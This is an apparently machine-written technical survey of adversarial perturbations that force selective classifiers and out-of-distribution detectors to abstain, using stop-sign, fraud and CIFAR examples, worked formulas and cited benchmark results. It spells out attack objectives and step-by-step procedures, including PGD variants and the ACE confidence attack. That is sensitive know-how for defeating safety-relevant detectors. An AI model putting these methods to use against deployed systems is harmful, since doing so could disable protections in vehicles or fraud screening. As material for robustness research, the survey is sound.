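# Adversarial inputs that force abstention in selective classifiers and out-of-distribution detectors

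## Reject options, novelty detectors and adversarial inputs

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. An ordinary classifier always returns a label, even for inputs it is very likely to get wrong. Where mistakes have serious consequences, designers often let the system decline to give a label. Some classifiers abstain when their confidence is low, and some systems use a separate detector to reject inputs unlike the training data. An attacker can cause a forced abstention by slightly changing an ordinary input that the system would have handled correctly, so that the system refuses it.

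*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the attack with a stop sign. A detector screens each image before it reaches a traffic-sign classifier. Normally the detector lets a photograph of a stop sign through, the classifier labels it, and the system acts on the label. The attacker changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, which lowers the image's familiarity score enough that the detector rejects it. The classifier would have labeled the sign correctly but never receives the image, so the system does not act on the sign.

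### Classifiers that may abstain

C. K. Chow analysed classification with a reject option in papers of 1957 and 1970, long before modern neural networks. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, define a selective classifier as a pair of functions (f, g). The predictor f proposes a label. The selection function g returns 1 if the system should give that label and 0 if it should answer "don't know". To build g, the designer takes a confidence score κ(x) and a rejection threshold θ:

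g(x) = 1 if κ(x) ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise.

Two numbers describe the performance of the pair. Coverage is the share of inputs that receive an answer, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[loss(f(x), y) · g(x)] / coverage

Here y is the true label, the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and E is the average over the distribution of inputs. Suppose a system answers 800 of 1,000 inputs and gets 8 of them wrong. Its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 1%. An attacker who forces abstention on 400 of the correctly answered inputs cuts coverage to 40%. Selective risk doubles to 2% because the same 8 errors are now out of 400 answers, although the system has made no new mistakes.

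Raising the threshold usually lowers selective risk but reduces coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv measured this tradeoff on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that was 93.54% accurate when it classified every image. With a target error of 5%, their system classified 95.96% of test images and got 4.86% of those wrong. With a target of 1%, it classified 78.56% and got 0.92% wrong. The method guarantees the stated risk with high probability, assuming that later inputs come from the same distribution as the sample used to set the threshold, but inputs chosen by an attacker break that assumption.

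The same design works for text. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) studied language models that answer a question only when a risk score is below a threshold. They used held-out questions to set the threshold to the largest value that kept the share of false answers within a target.

If the designer can put a price on errors and rejections, Chow's rule gives the best threshold. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, state it for the case where a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs c. Let p be the true probability of the most likely class for a given input. Answering with that class costs 1 − p on average, while rejecting costs c. Rejection is therefore cheaper when 1 − p is greater than c:

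reject when p < 1 − c.

At p = 1 − c, answering and rejecting have the same expected loss. Each decision affects only the loss on its own input, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss each time also minimises the total. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (Soen, 2025) gives the general rule for any loss, which is to reject when the expected loss of answering is at least c.

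With c = 0.1, the threshold is 0.9. If the top class has probability 0.95, the expected loss from answering is 0.05, which is less than c, so the system should answer. If the top class has probability 0.85, the expected loss is 0.15 and the system should reject. The rule gives up many correct answers to avoid a smaller number of wrong ones. Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020) point out in *ATRO* that with two classes, rejection is useful only if c is below 0.5. The more likely class always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the expected loss from answering is never more than 0.5.

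Chow's rule uses true probabilities, but a deployed classifier has only estimates, which Charoenphakdee and colleagues note are hard to get right with deep networks. An attacker can manipulate these estimates. With c = 0.1, lowering the estimated probability of "stop sign" from 0.95 to 0.89 is enough to force abstention, even though "stop sign" remains the top class by a wide margin. A smaller c raises the threshold, so a smaller drop in the estimate is enough.

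### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Chow's rule handles uncertainty among known classes, but a mailbox shown to a traffic-sign classifier belongs to none of them. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) separate ambiguity rejection, for inputs in regions where the model cannot reliably tell the label, from novelty rejection, for inputs too dissimilar to the training examples.

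An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector performs novelty rejection by computing a familiarity score for each input and rejecting inputs that score below a threshold. The detector can run before the classifier as an independent filter. Hendrickx and colleagues note that such a filter works with any predictor but often rejects less well because it cannot learn from the predictor's mistakes. Many detectors for neural networks instead compute their score from the classifier's own internal values, and three such scores recur in the literature.

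The simplest is the maximum softmax probability. A neural classifier ends with one raw number per class, the logit zᵢ. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1, and the score is the largest of them:

pᵢ(x) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

S(x) = maxᵢ pᵢ(x)

Hendrycks and Gimpel (*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, 2016) showed that a classifier's top softmax probability tends to be higher for correctly classified inputs than for misclassified or OOD ones, so the same score can be used to reject both. However, the score is a poor estimate of the probability that a prediction is correct. Their handwritten-digit classifier gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. Real digits usually scored higher than noise, so the score was still useful for ranking.

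Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps information which softmax discards. The energy of an input is

E(x) = −T · log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where T is a scaling constant called the temperature. Familiar inputs tend to have low energy, so the familiarity score is −E(x). Adding 5 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities exactly as they were but raises −E(x) by 5. In one of the paper's examples, a CIFAR-10 photograph and an unfamiliar picture of a house number had top softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, which are almost impossible to separate. Their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

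The third score measures distance in feature space, that is, among the vectors of numbers that a hidden layer of the network produces. Training images of one class tend to cluster there. The designer computes the mean vector μₖ of each class k and a covariance matrix C, which records how the features vary around those means. For an input with feature vector h(x), the score is

M(x) = maxₖ −(h(x) − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h(x) − μₖ).

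This score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. C⁻¹ gives deviations less weight in directions where the training features vary a lot. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) computes the score at several layers and combines the results. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) describes the layer just before the logits as a common choice, and explains that all classes share one matrix because a single class usually has too few examples to fit its own.

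Whichever score they use, designers commonly set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of clean in-distribution inputs, then report the share of OOD inputs it also accepts. Liu and colleagues found that, at this setting, a CIFAR-10 detector based on maximum softmax probability accepted 51.04% of OOD images on average, compared with 33.01% for one based on energy.

The detector rejects the other 5% of in-distribution inputs by design, so it turns away 500 of 10,000 ordinary test images with no attacker present. This clean false-rejection rate depends only on where the scores of unaltered images fall relative to the threshold. The rate under attack depends on how far an attacker can move those scores by changing the pixels, which the clean rate does not measure. Two detectors could both reject 5% of clean images while one rejects 6% of attacked images and the other rejects nearly all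 of them.

Researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel explain it as the probability that a detector gives a randomly drawn in-distribution input a higher familiarity score than a randomly drawn OOD input. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%.

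### How an attacker finds the change

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a model fail. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make. For images, it usually limits the change to each pixel value separately. On a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 1/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each colour value by one of the 256 levels that an ordinary image file can store.

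Finding the most damaging perturbation exactly is computationally intractable for neural networks, so attackers search by approximation. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker picks an objective L, a number that grows as the attack gets closer to success, and repeats one update:

δₙ₊₁ = P(δₙ + α · sign(∇L(x + δₙ))).

Here δₙ is the perturbation after n steps. The attacker uses the gradient ∇L to find whether raising or lowering each pixel's value increases the objective, then moves the pixel by a fixed step α in that direction. The projection P then cuts any pixel change larger than ε back to ε. Against a classifier, L is usually the loss on the true label. Against an OOD detector, the attacker instead follows the gradient of the detector's score (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024, *Out-of-Distribution Data*). PGD may miss the worst perturbation,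 so the damage it finds is a lower bound on the damage possible.

Calculating the gradient requires access to the model's parameters, so PGD in this form is a white-box attack. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. Kato and colleagues observe that an attacker who targets only the classifier is weaker than one who also targets the rejection function, so testing with the weaker attacker can make a selective classifier look safer than it is.

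Chen and colleagues used white-box PGD to attack OOD detectors for German traffic signs. The maximum-softmax detector's AUROC fell from 98.45% on clean images to 73.27% under a ten-step attack with a budget of 1/255. This drop does not isolate false rejection, because the attack pushed signs towards rejection and OOD images towards acceptance. AUROC also averages over all thresholds, so it does not show how many signs a detector would reject at the one threshold in use.

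### Wrong answers and missing answers

Computer security distinguishes attacks on integrity, which make a system produce wrong results, from attacks on availability, which stop it from producing results. Systems that can reject inputs are vulnerable to both. In an outlier attack, the attacker perturbs an OOD input until the detector accepts it. In Chen and colleagues' example, the classifier then labels a perturbed mailbox as a stop sign. This accepted error is a failure of integrity. In an inlier attack, the attacker perturbs an in-distribution input, such as a stop sign, until the detector rejects it, which is a failure of availability.

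The harm from a missing answer depends on what happens after the rejection. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a system that hands difficult cases to a human expert, where a forced abstention takes extra labour and time. Geifman and El-Yaniv imagine an autopilot that disengages and alerts the driver. In the stop-sign example, nobody takes over, and a missing answer may be as dangerous as a wrong one.

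All of this assumes that the altered stop sign is still an in-distribution input. If it were not, the detector would be right to reject it. Chen and colleagues consider only perturbations that preserve the meaning of an image, and they treat the resulting images as in-distribution by definition. Karunanayake and colleagues reach a similar position by distinguishing two kinds of data shift. A semantic shift introduces classes absent from training, such as the mailbox. A covariate shift changes the appearance of a known class, and adversarial perturbations are the covariate shift that stays closest to the training data. Most OOD detectors are designed to catch semantic shifts.

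Chen and colleagues also perturbed CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 1/255, targeting the classifier but not the detectors. They then tested nine detectors set to accept 95% of clean images. The detectors rejected between 4.02% and 12.95% of the perturbed images, compared with 5% of clean ones. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, they rejected between 0.06% and 8.08%. This evidence is suggestive at most, because it relies on detectors that the same paper shows are easy to fool. The stronger argument is that a person looking at the picture still sees a stop sign.

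Rejecting a perturbed image can also be reasonable, because the image is not a sample from the training distribution. Cameras do not produce noise tuned to a network's gradients. Hendrickx and colleagues list adversarial examples, alongside broken sensors, among the reasons an input may differ from the training data, and an operator worried about tampering might want such inputs rejected. The argument is stronger for larger perturbations, which is why some robustness measures make the penalty for a rejection depend on the size of the change. It is weakest for changes of one brightness step per pixel, where a stop sign is as legible as before and the vehicle still has to stop.

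## Pushing an ordinary input over a detector's threshold

To force abstention, an attacker has to lower an input's score to just below the rejection threshold. How much the input must change depends on how far above the threshold its score starts and how quickly the score falls as the input changes. For a linear model, exact formulas give the size of this change, and parts of them carry over to neural networks.

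### Three budgets in a linear model

Take a classifier with two classes, +1 and −1. It computes one logit from n features,

z(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

and returns the sign of z as its label. Its confidence in that label is 1 / (1 + exp(−|z|)), so a confidence threshold is equivalent to a threshold t on |z|. The model answers if |z| is at least t and abstains otherwise. Suppose an input has true label +1 and a logit of m, where m is greater than t. The model then answers correctly, and m is the input's margin.

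The attacker may change each feature by at most ε. Changing feature i by δᵢ changes the logit by wᵢδᵢ. The logit therefore falls fastest if the attacker lowers every feature that has a positive weight and raises every feature that has a negative one. Using the whole budget on every feature lowers the logit by

ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Dividing the required fall in the logit by ‖w‖₁ gives the budget for each goal.

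Suppose the model has 1,000 features, each with a weight of 0.02 or −0.02, so ‖w‖₁ = 20. The input has a margin of 4, which gives a confidence of 98.2%. The model answers only if its confidence is at least 90%, so the margin threshold is t = log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.197.

| Attacker's goal | Logit to reach | Budget per feature | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced abstention | just below t | (m − t) / ‖w‖₁ | 0.09 |
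| Wrong label from a model with no reject option | just below 0 | m / ‖w‖₁ | 0.20 |
| Accepted error | −t | (m + t) / ‖w‖₁ | 0.31 |

With the reject option, an attacker needs a budget of 0.31 instead of 0.20 to cause an accepted wrong answer, but only 0.09 to force an abstention. Both new budgets differ from 0.20 by t/‖w‖₁, or 0.11. A stricter threshold widens the gap. At a required confidence of 0.95, t is 2.944, and the budget is 0.05 for forcing an abstention and 0.35 for causing a wrong answer.

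Small changes are enough because their effects add up over many features. If the attacker moved each feature up or down by 0.09 at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the logit would typically move by only about 0.06. The logit must fall by 1.80 to force abstention, which is about 32 times as much. The detector can therefore accept an input with random noise added but abstain when an attacker chooses changes of the same size. With more features, the attacker can change each one by less. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so with weights of 0.02 and the same margin, a change of 0.029 per value, or about 7.5/255, would force abstention.

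An attacker with a large budget must avoid overshooting. If the attacker in the example uses a budget of 0.35 to push the logit as low as possible, the logit reaches −3. The model then gives the wrong label with 95% confidence, which is an accepted error. To force abstention, the attacker has to stop when the logit is near zero.

### What changes in a deep network

In a deep network, the gradient of the familiarity score takes the place of the weights. If S(x) is the score and θ the threshold, a first estimate of the budget for forced abstention is

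(S(x) − θ) / ‖∇S(x)‖₁.

The gradient changes as the image changes, so this estimate is reliable only for very small perturbations. An attacker using PGD recomputes the gradient at every step.

The order of the three budgets partly survives. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove an inequality that holds for any classifier with logits. Let γ be the gap between the largest logit and the second largest, and let Δ be the vector of changes that a perturbation causes in the logits. If the perturbation changes the label, then

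γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖₂,

where ‖Δ‖₂ is the ordinary length of the vector. To change the label, a perturbation has to close the gap between two logits. For a given length of Δ, it closes the most when it lowers one logit and raises the other by the same amount.

The same reasoning extends to abstention when a network has only two logits, because its confidence then depends only on the gap between them. Shrinking the gap from γ to the threshold t requires moving the logits by at least (γ − t)/√2, and producing an accepted error requires moving them by at least (γ + t)/√2. With a gap of 4 and a threshold of 2.197, the logits must move at least 1.27 to force abstention, 2.83 to change the label and 4.38 to produce an accepted error. These distances are measured in logit space, and the pixel change needed to cover them differs from network to network.

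Suppose a detector abstains when the maximum softmax probability falls below a threshold, and the threshold is above 0.5. Forcing it to abstain then never requires a larger pixel perturbation than changing the label. Take any perturbation within the budget that changes the label, and scale it up gradually from zero. When the label first changes, two classes tie for the highest probability, so neither can be above 0.5 and the detector abstains. The perturbation at that point is no larger than the full one, so it is also within the budget.

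Having more classes gives the attacker more ways to lower confidence. With two classes, confidence falls to 0.9 when the gap between the logits narrows to 2.197. With ten classes, if the nine lower logits are equal, it falls to 0.9 at a gap of log 81, or 4.39. The attacker can raise nine logits a little without bringing any of them close to the highest, which also helps in attacks that must keep the predicted label.

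None of these orderings necessarily holds for a detector that uses the energy or a distance in feature space. Its threshold is not tied to the boundaries between classes, so an attacker may be able to force a rejection on an input whose label they cannot change, or the reverse.

Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) built a two-dimensional example in *HALO*. Two squares in a plane contain the points of two known classes, and two more contain outliers. The attacker may move each coordinate by up to 1.5. They trained a small neural network to be confident on the known classes and uncertain on the outliers, and rejected points whose top probability was below 0.9. The network separated all the clean points, but attacks could push some of them across the classification boundary and some across the detection boundary. The areas the attacker could reach from the different squares did not overlap,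 so a network could have resisted every attack, but ordinary training had put the boundaries too close to the data.

### The two inlier attacks

Chen and colleagues designed two white-box attacks based on PGD, one for detectors that use softmax confidence and one for detectors that use Mahalanobis distance.

The softmax attack makes the network as undecided as possible. For a network with K classes and an in-distribution image x, it works as follows:

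1. Choose a random perturbation δ within the budget.
2. Run the network on x + δ to get the class probabilities p₁, …, p_K.
3. Compute the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and these probabilities, ℓ = −(1/K) Σᵢ log pᵢ.
4. Take a PGD step that lowers ℓ, and return to step 2 until the set number of steps is complete.

The loss ℓ is smallest when every class has probability 1/K. With ten classes, a network that gives one class a probability of 0.99 and splits the rest equally has a loss of 6.12, while a uniform output has a loss of 2.30. The derivative of ℓ with respect to the logit of class j is pⱼ − 1/K. In this example it is 0.89 for the top class and about −0.10 for each of the others, so the attack reduces ℓ by lowering the top logit and raising the other nine. At a uniform output the derivatives are all zero, so minimizing ℓ does not push the input on toward a confident wrong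 prediction. This solves the overshooting problem from the linear model.

For OOD images, Chen and colleagues reverse the aim. They minimise the output's entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread across the classes, so that the network becomes confident in one of them.

The same softmax attack works on two stronger detectors. ODIN divides the logits by a large temperature, 1,000 in these experiments, and adjusts each image slightly to raise its confidence before scoring it. Outlier exposure trains the classifier on the labelled images and also trains it to give a uniform output on a large collection of unrelated images. Both methods still reject an image when its softmax confidence is low.

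The Mahalanobis detector needs a different attack because it measures distances in feature space at several layers. It combines the layer scores M₁(x), M₂(x), … into a single number between 0 and 1,

q(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₁M₁(x) + α₂M₂(x) + … + b))),

with weights α and a constant b learned from examples of in-distribution and OOD images. A higher q means a more familiar image. The attacker takes PGD steps that increase −log q(x), which lowers the weighted sum of the layer scores. The classifier's output plays no part in this objective. The full detector also adjusts each image slightly before scoring it, as ODIN does, but the attack omits that adjustment. It therefore follows the gradient of a slightly different score from the one it has to lower, and a more exact attack might do more damage.

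### Results on undefended detectors

Chen and colleagues, who believed they were the first to study inlier attacks, tested detectors built on DenseNet, a standard image network of the time. In the main experiment, the in-distribution images came from CIFAR-10 and the OOD images from six other collections: house numbers, textures, places and three sets of scenes. The attacks took ten steps with a budget of 1/255, and further tests used budgets of up to 4/255. The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over the six OOD collections.

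| Detector | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 91.61 | 10.34 | 1.16 | 0.12 |
| ODIN | 93.92 | 28.45 | 5.67 | 1.06 |
| Mahalanobis | 88.53 | 32.54 | 5.90 | 1.05 |
| Outlier exposure | 98.54 | 25.13 | 5.99 | 1.48 |
| Outlier exposure with ODIN | 98.55 | 34.29 | 8.89 | 2.69 |

An AUROC of 10.34% is far worse than chance. It means the detector ranked the attacked OOD image above the attacked CIFAR-10 image in about nine out of ten pairs. Good performance on clean images gave little protection against attack. Outlier exposure was almost perfect without an attacker, but at 1/255 it had a lower AUROC than the Mahalanobis detector, which had the worst clean result.

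Traffic signs were harder to attack. Outlier exposure's AUROC fell from 99.92% on clean images to 96.09% at 1/255 and 66.91% at 4/255. The maximum-softmax detector's AUROC fell from 73.27% at 1/255 to 26.11% at 2/255. A likely reason is that the network had larger margins on signs. The traffic-sign classifier still classified 88.47% of images correctly under a separate attack on its predicted labels with a budget of 1/255, compared with 25.38% for the CIFAR-10 classifier.

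Chen and colleagues ran each experiment only once, but the falls are so large that random variation between runs is unlikely to explain them. Their paper also proposes a defence called ALOE.

### Why these figures do not give a rejection rate

As in the traffic-sign test, the attacks pushed in-distribution images towards rejection and OOD images towards acceptance. Either attack alone could reverse the ranking and produce the same AUROC, but only the attack on in-distribution images causes false rejections. Lyons Keenan and colleagues note that attacking both kinds of image at once effectively doubles the perturbation budget.

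The second metric in the paper, the share of OOD images that pass when 95% of in-distribution images do, is also a poor measure of forced abstention, because the evaluator resets the threshold so that 95% of the *attacked* in-distribution images pass. This fixes the false-rejection rate at 5% with or without an attacker, so all the damage appears as accepted OOD images. For outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, the share of OOD images that pass rose from 4.47% to 99.99% under attack.

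When Lyons Keenan and colleagues attacked only CIFAR-10 images and left the OOD images from CIFAR-100 alone, an outlier-exposure detector accepted 100% of the OOD images, up from 36.92%. Resetting the threshold caused this increase, since the OOD images had not changed. A deployed detector keeps its old threshold, so the attack would have made it reject CIFAR-10 images instead.

Chen and colleagues report detection error, which is the average of the false-rejection and false-acceptance rates at the threshold that minimizes that average. For maximum softmax probability and for outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, the attack raised it to 50%, the same as for a detector that accepts everything. The two error rates must then add up to about 100% or more at any threshold, including the deployed one. A detector that accepted 60% of the attacked OOD images therefore rejected at least about 40% of the attacked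 CIFAR-10 images, but one that accepted 95% may have rejected only about 5%. The results prove that the detectors failed but only partly constrain how much of the failure was forced abstention.

### Attacks on ordinary inputs alone

More recent experiments attack in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs separately. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used 40 PGD steps with a budget of 8/255, again pushing the output towards uniform. When they attacked only the CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC of an outlier-exposure detector fell from 90.63% to 0.37% against CIFAR-100, from 96.58% to 2.46% against textures, and from 99.68% to 4.24% against house numbers.

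These figures give a bound on the rejection rate at a deployed threshold. At the threshold that accepts 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images, the detector also accepts 36.92% of CIFAR-100 images, so the other 63.08% score below the threshold. Let a be the share of attacked CIFAR-10 images that the detector accepts at the same threshold. Each of these scores higher than all the rejected CIFAR-100 images, so the AUROC must be at least a × 63.08%. The measured AUROC was 0.37%, so a is at most 0.37/63.08, or about 0.6%. The detector would therefore reject at least 99.4% of the attacked images, compared with 5% of clean ones.

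A similar calculation works for traffic signs, where Lyons Keenan and colleagues used textures as the OOD images. The AUROC was 98.76% on clean images and 4.75% when they attacked only the signs. The clean figure limits how many textures the detector can accept at the threshold that passes 95% of signs. Each accepted texture scores higher than the 5% of signs that the detector rejects, so the share of accepted textures times 5% cannot exceed 1.24%, the gap between the clean AUROC and 100%. The detector therefore accepts at most 24.8% of textures and rejects at least 75.2%. By the earlier argument, it can accept at most 4.75/75.2, or 6.3%, of the attacked signs, so more than nine in ten would never reach the classifier, even though a driver could still read them.

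In the paper's driving example, an attacker causes a vehicle to mistake a clear, ordinary scene for an anomalous one. The vehicle might then slow down or change its route for no reason, making it less efficient and less reliable.

A detector that resists outlier attacks can still be vulnerable to inlier attacks. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tested ATOM, which trains a detector to resist only altered OOD images. With textures as the OOD images, ATOM's AUROC was 98.84% on clean data, 76.81% under an outlier attack, and 11.40% under an inlier attack.

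*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) tests detectors on ordinary networks trained without outlier exposure. Its attack also uses 40 PGD steps, but follows the gradient of the detector's own score. The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over several OOD collections.

| In-distribution data and detector | Images attacked | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
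|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum softmax | in-distribution | 68.44 | 48.73 | 27.89 |
| CIFAR-10, maximum softmax | OOD | 57.81 | 25.06 | 3.76 |
| CIFAR-10, energy | in-distribution | 72.34 | 51.22 | 20.79 |
| CIFAR-10, energy | OOD | 55.20 | 22.85 | 3.24 |
| CIFAR-100, maximum softmax | in-distribution | 49.66 | 32.40 | 18.46 |
| CIFAR-100, maximum softmax | OOD | 43.06 | 21.83 | 5.73 |
| CIFAR-100, energy | in-distribution | 48.83 | 20.47 | 2.11 |
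| CIFAR-100, energy | OOD | 47.35 | 22.73 | 5.23 |

On CIFAR-10, the outlier attack did more damage than the inlier attack at every perturbation budget. On CIFAR-100, the energy detector was slightly more vulnerable to the inlier attack at 4/255 and 8/255. False rejection is therefore not always the easier failure to cause. In the linear model, it takes a smaller perturbation than an accepted error on the same input, but an outlier attack starts from a different image, which may already be close to the threshold.

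The damage on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is much smaller than in the experiments of Lyons Keenan and colleagues. Part of the difference may come from training, because outlier exposure trains a network to give the uniform outputs that the inlier attack is designed to produce. The objective may also matter for the maximum-softmax detector. The derivative of the top probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small value does no harm, but when the network is very confident about an image, rounding can turn the gradient into zero and stall the attack. An objective that pushes towards a uniform output does not have this problem. But stalling cannot be the whole explanation, because the energy score does not level off in this way and its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was still 20.79%.

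Stoica and colleagues also tested a detector that estimates how close an image is to the boundaries between classes. It held up somewhat better on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 76.23% at a perturbation budget of 2/255, but its AUROC also fell below chance, to 35.54%, at 8/255.

### Attacks aimed at the classifier

Most adversarial examples are built to change the label a classifier assigns, and they rarely cause rejection. In the classifier attack by Chen and colleagues described earlier, the detectors rejected only about 4% to 13% of the altered CIFAR-10 images. The maximum-softmax detector rejected 10.75% and the Mahalanobis detector 7.13%.

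The attack did succeed against the classifier, whose accuracy fell from 94.08% to 25.38%, so about 74.6% of the images were mislabeled. At least 63.9% of all the attacked images became accepted errors, even if every image that the maximum-softmax detector rejected was mislabeled. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell to 7.29% and the detector rejected just 0.06% of the images, so at least 92.6% became accepted errors.

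In the linear example, an attacker who wants a wrong label pushes the logit as far as the budget allows. With a budget of 0.25, the logit ends at −1 and the model abstains instead. With a budget of 0.35, the logit passes beyond the rejection region and the model outputs the wrong label. Strong attacks on the classifier therefore tend to produce confident mistakes.

Kalita and Singh measured this effect on 14 CIFAR-10 networks. They attacked the classifier and tested how well various scores separated the attacked images from clean ones. For maximum softmax probability, the AUROC was 37.0% at 2/255, 10.5% at 4/255 and 2.3% at 8/255. These values are below 50% because attacked images usually scored as more familiar than clean ones. At the largest budget, an attacked image had higher confidence than a clean one in almost 98% of random pairs. The energy score gave nearly identical results.

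A Mahalanobis detector, which measures distance in feature space, behaved differently. Its AUROC rose from 72.3% at 2/255 to 80.0% at 4/255 and 87.5% at 8/255, so it was better at distinguishing attacked images as the perturbation budget grew. An operator who uses such a detector should expect attacks on the classifier to cause some rejections, particularly when the perturbations are large. To force rejections reliably from softmax and energy detectors, an attacker has to target the detector's score directly.

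Research papers use "robust" for both situations. Karunanayake and colleagues reserve "robust OOD detection" for resistance to attacks on the detector, in either direction, and use "unified robustness" for methods that handle attacks on the classifier together with unaltered OOD inputs. The experiments in *TriScore* (2026) test the second kind of robustness. The attacker alters an image to make the classifier give a wrong label, and the detector then scores the altered image. Attacks that limit the change to each pixel have a budget of 4/255. A good result in such a test doesn't show that the detector resists forced abstention, because the attacker never tried to cause it.

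The same rejection can also be a success under one convention and an error under the other. A designer who wants to catch tampering counts the rejection of an altered in-distribution image as a success. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats it as an error and criticises detectors that classify attacked in-distribution samples as OOD. It also says that very little existing work addresses detection when both in-distribution and OOD data are attacked.

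## Lowering a classifier's confidence without changing its answer

An attacker who only wants a rejection doesn't need to control which class the classifier ranks first, but some attacks keep the top class the same and change only its confidence. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from fraud detection, where a neural network classifies users by their links to other users. A fraudster forms new links to both honest and fraudulent accounts, which lowers the network's confidence that this user is a fraudster from 99% to 60%. The label is still "fraudulent", but the score is too low for automatic action, so the case waits for a human reviewer.

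Accuracy monitoring compares predicted labels with true labels, so it misses an attack that changes neither. Dang and colleagues point out that developers would retrain or discard a model if they saw its accuracy fall. If only the confidence is wrong, they keep using the model and pay for more human reviews. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, class underconfidence attacks as a threat to availability. In their medical example, a doctor spends extra time on tumour scans because an attacker has raised the system's uncertainty about them. A model's owner can also train it to give low confidence, but the attacks described here change only the input.

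### Ten inputs at one threshold

The classifier in this example answers when its confidence is at least 0.80. It classifies eight of the ten inputs below correctly. The first attack lowers its confidence in the correct predictions, and the second also raises its confidence in the wrong ones.

| Input | Prediction | Before | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
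| 2 | correct | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 3 | correct | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 4 | correct | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 5 | correct | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 6 | correct | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 7 | correct | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 9 | correct | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.82 |

Before the attack, the system answers inputs 1 to 8 and gets one wrong, so coverage is 80% and selective risk is 12.5%. After the first attack, it answers only inputs 1, 2, 3 and 8. Coverage falls to 40% and selective risk rises to 25%, even though it still gets only one wrong. After the second attack, it answers five inputs and gets two wrong, so coverage is 50% and selective risk is 40%.

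Accuracy over all ten inputs is 80% throughout. An operator who tracked either coverage or accuracy on the answered inputs would notice both attacks. The second attack lowers coverage less, because the newly accepted error partly offsets the rejected correct answers.

### The ACE attack

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, introduced an attack of the second kind, called ACE (Attack on Confidence Estimation). It treats each image as follows:

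1. Compute the gradient of the confidence in the predicted class with respect to the pixels, and keep only its sign.
2. If the prediction is correct, move every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the confidence. If it is wrong, move every pixel by ε in the opposite direction.
3. Run the classifier on the result. If the label is the same as before, stop and use this image.
4. If the label has changed, halve ε and return to step 2. After 15 failures, leave the image unaltered.

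ACE computes the gradient once, while PGD recomputes it at every step. The attacker must know which predictions are correct, which is easy for one stop sign but harder for thousands of images. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest getting the missing labels from another accurate model. In the black-box version, the attacker computes the gradient on substitute models and queries the target only for its predicted labels.

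To measure the damage, they used the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Sort the n test predictions from most to least confident, and let rᵢ be the error rate among the first i. Then

AURC = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over every possible coverage. Before either attack in the ten-input example, the selective risk is zero at the seven lowest coverages and 1/8, 1/9 and 2/10 at the other three, so the AURC is 0.044. It rises to 0.131 after the first attack and 0.377 after the second.

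The AURC results can be compared with two reference values. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the expected AURC would equal the overall error rate e. If every wrong prediction had higher confidence than every correct one, selective risk would be 1 up to a coverage of e, and e divided by the coverage after that. On a large test set, the AURC would then be e + e · ln(1/e), the worst value possible without changing a predicted label.

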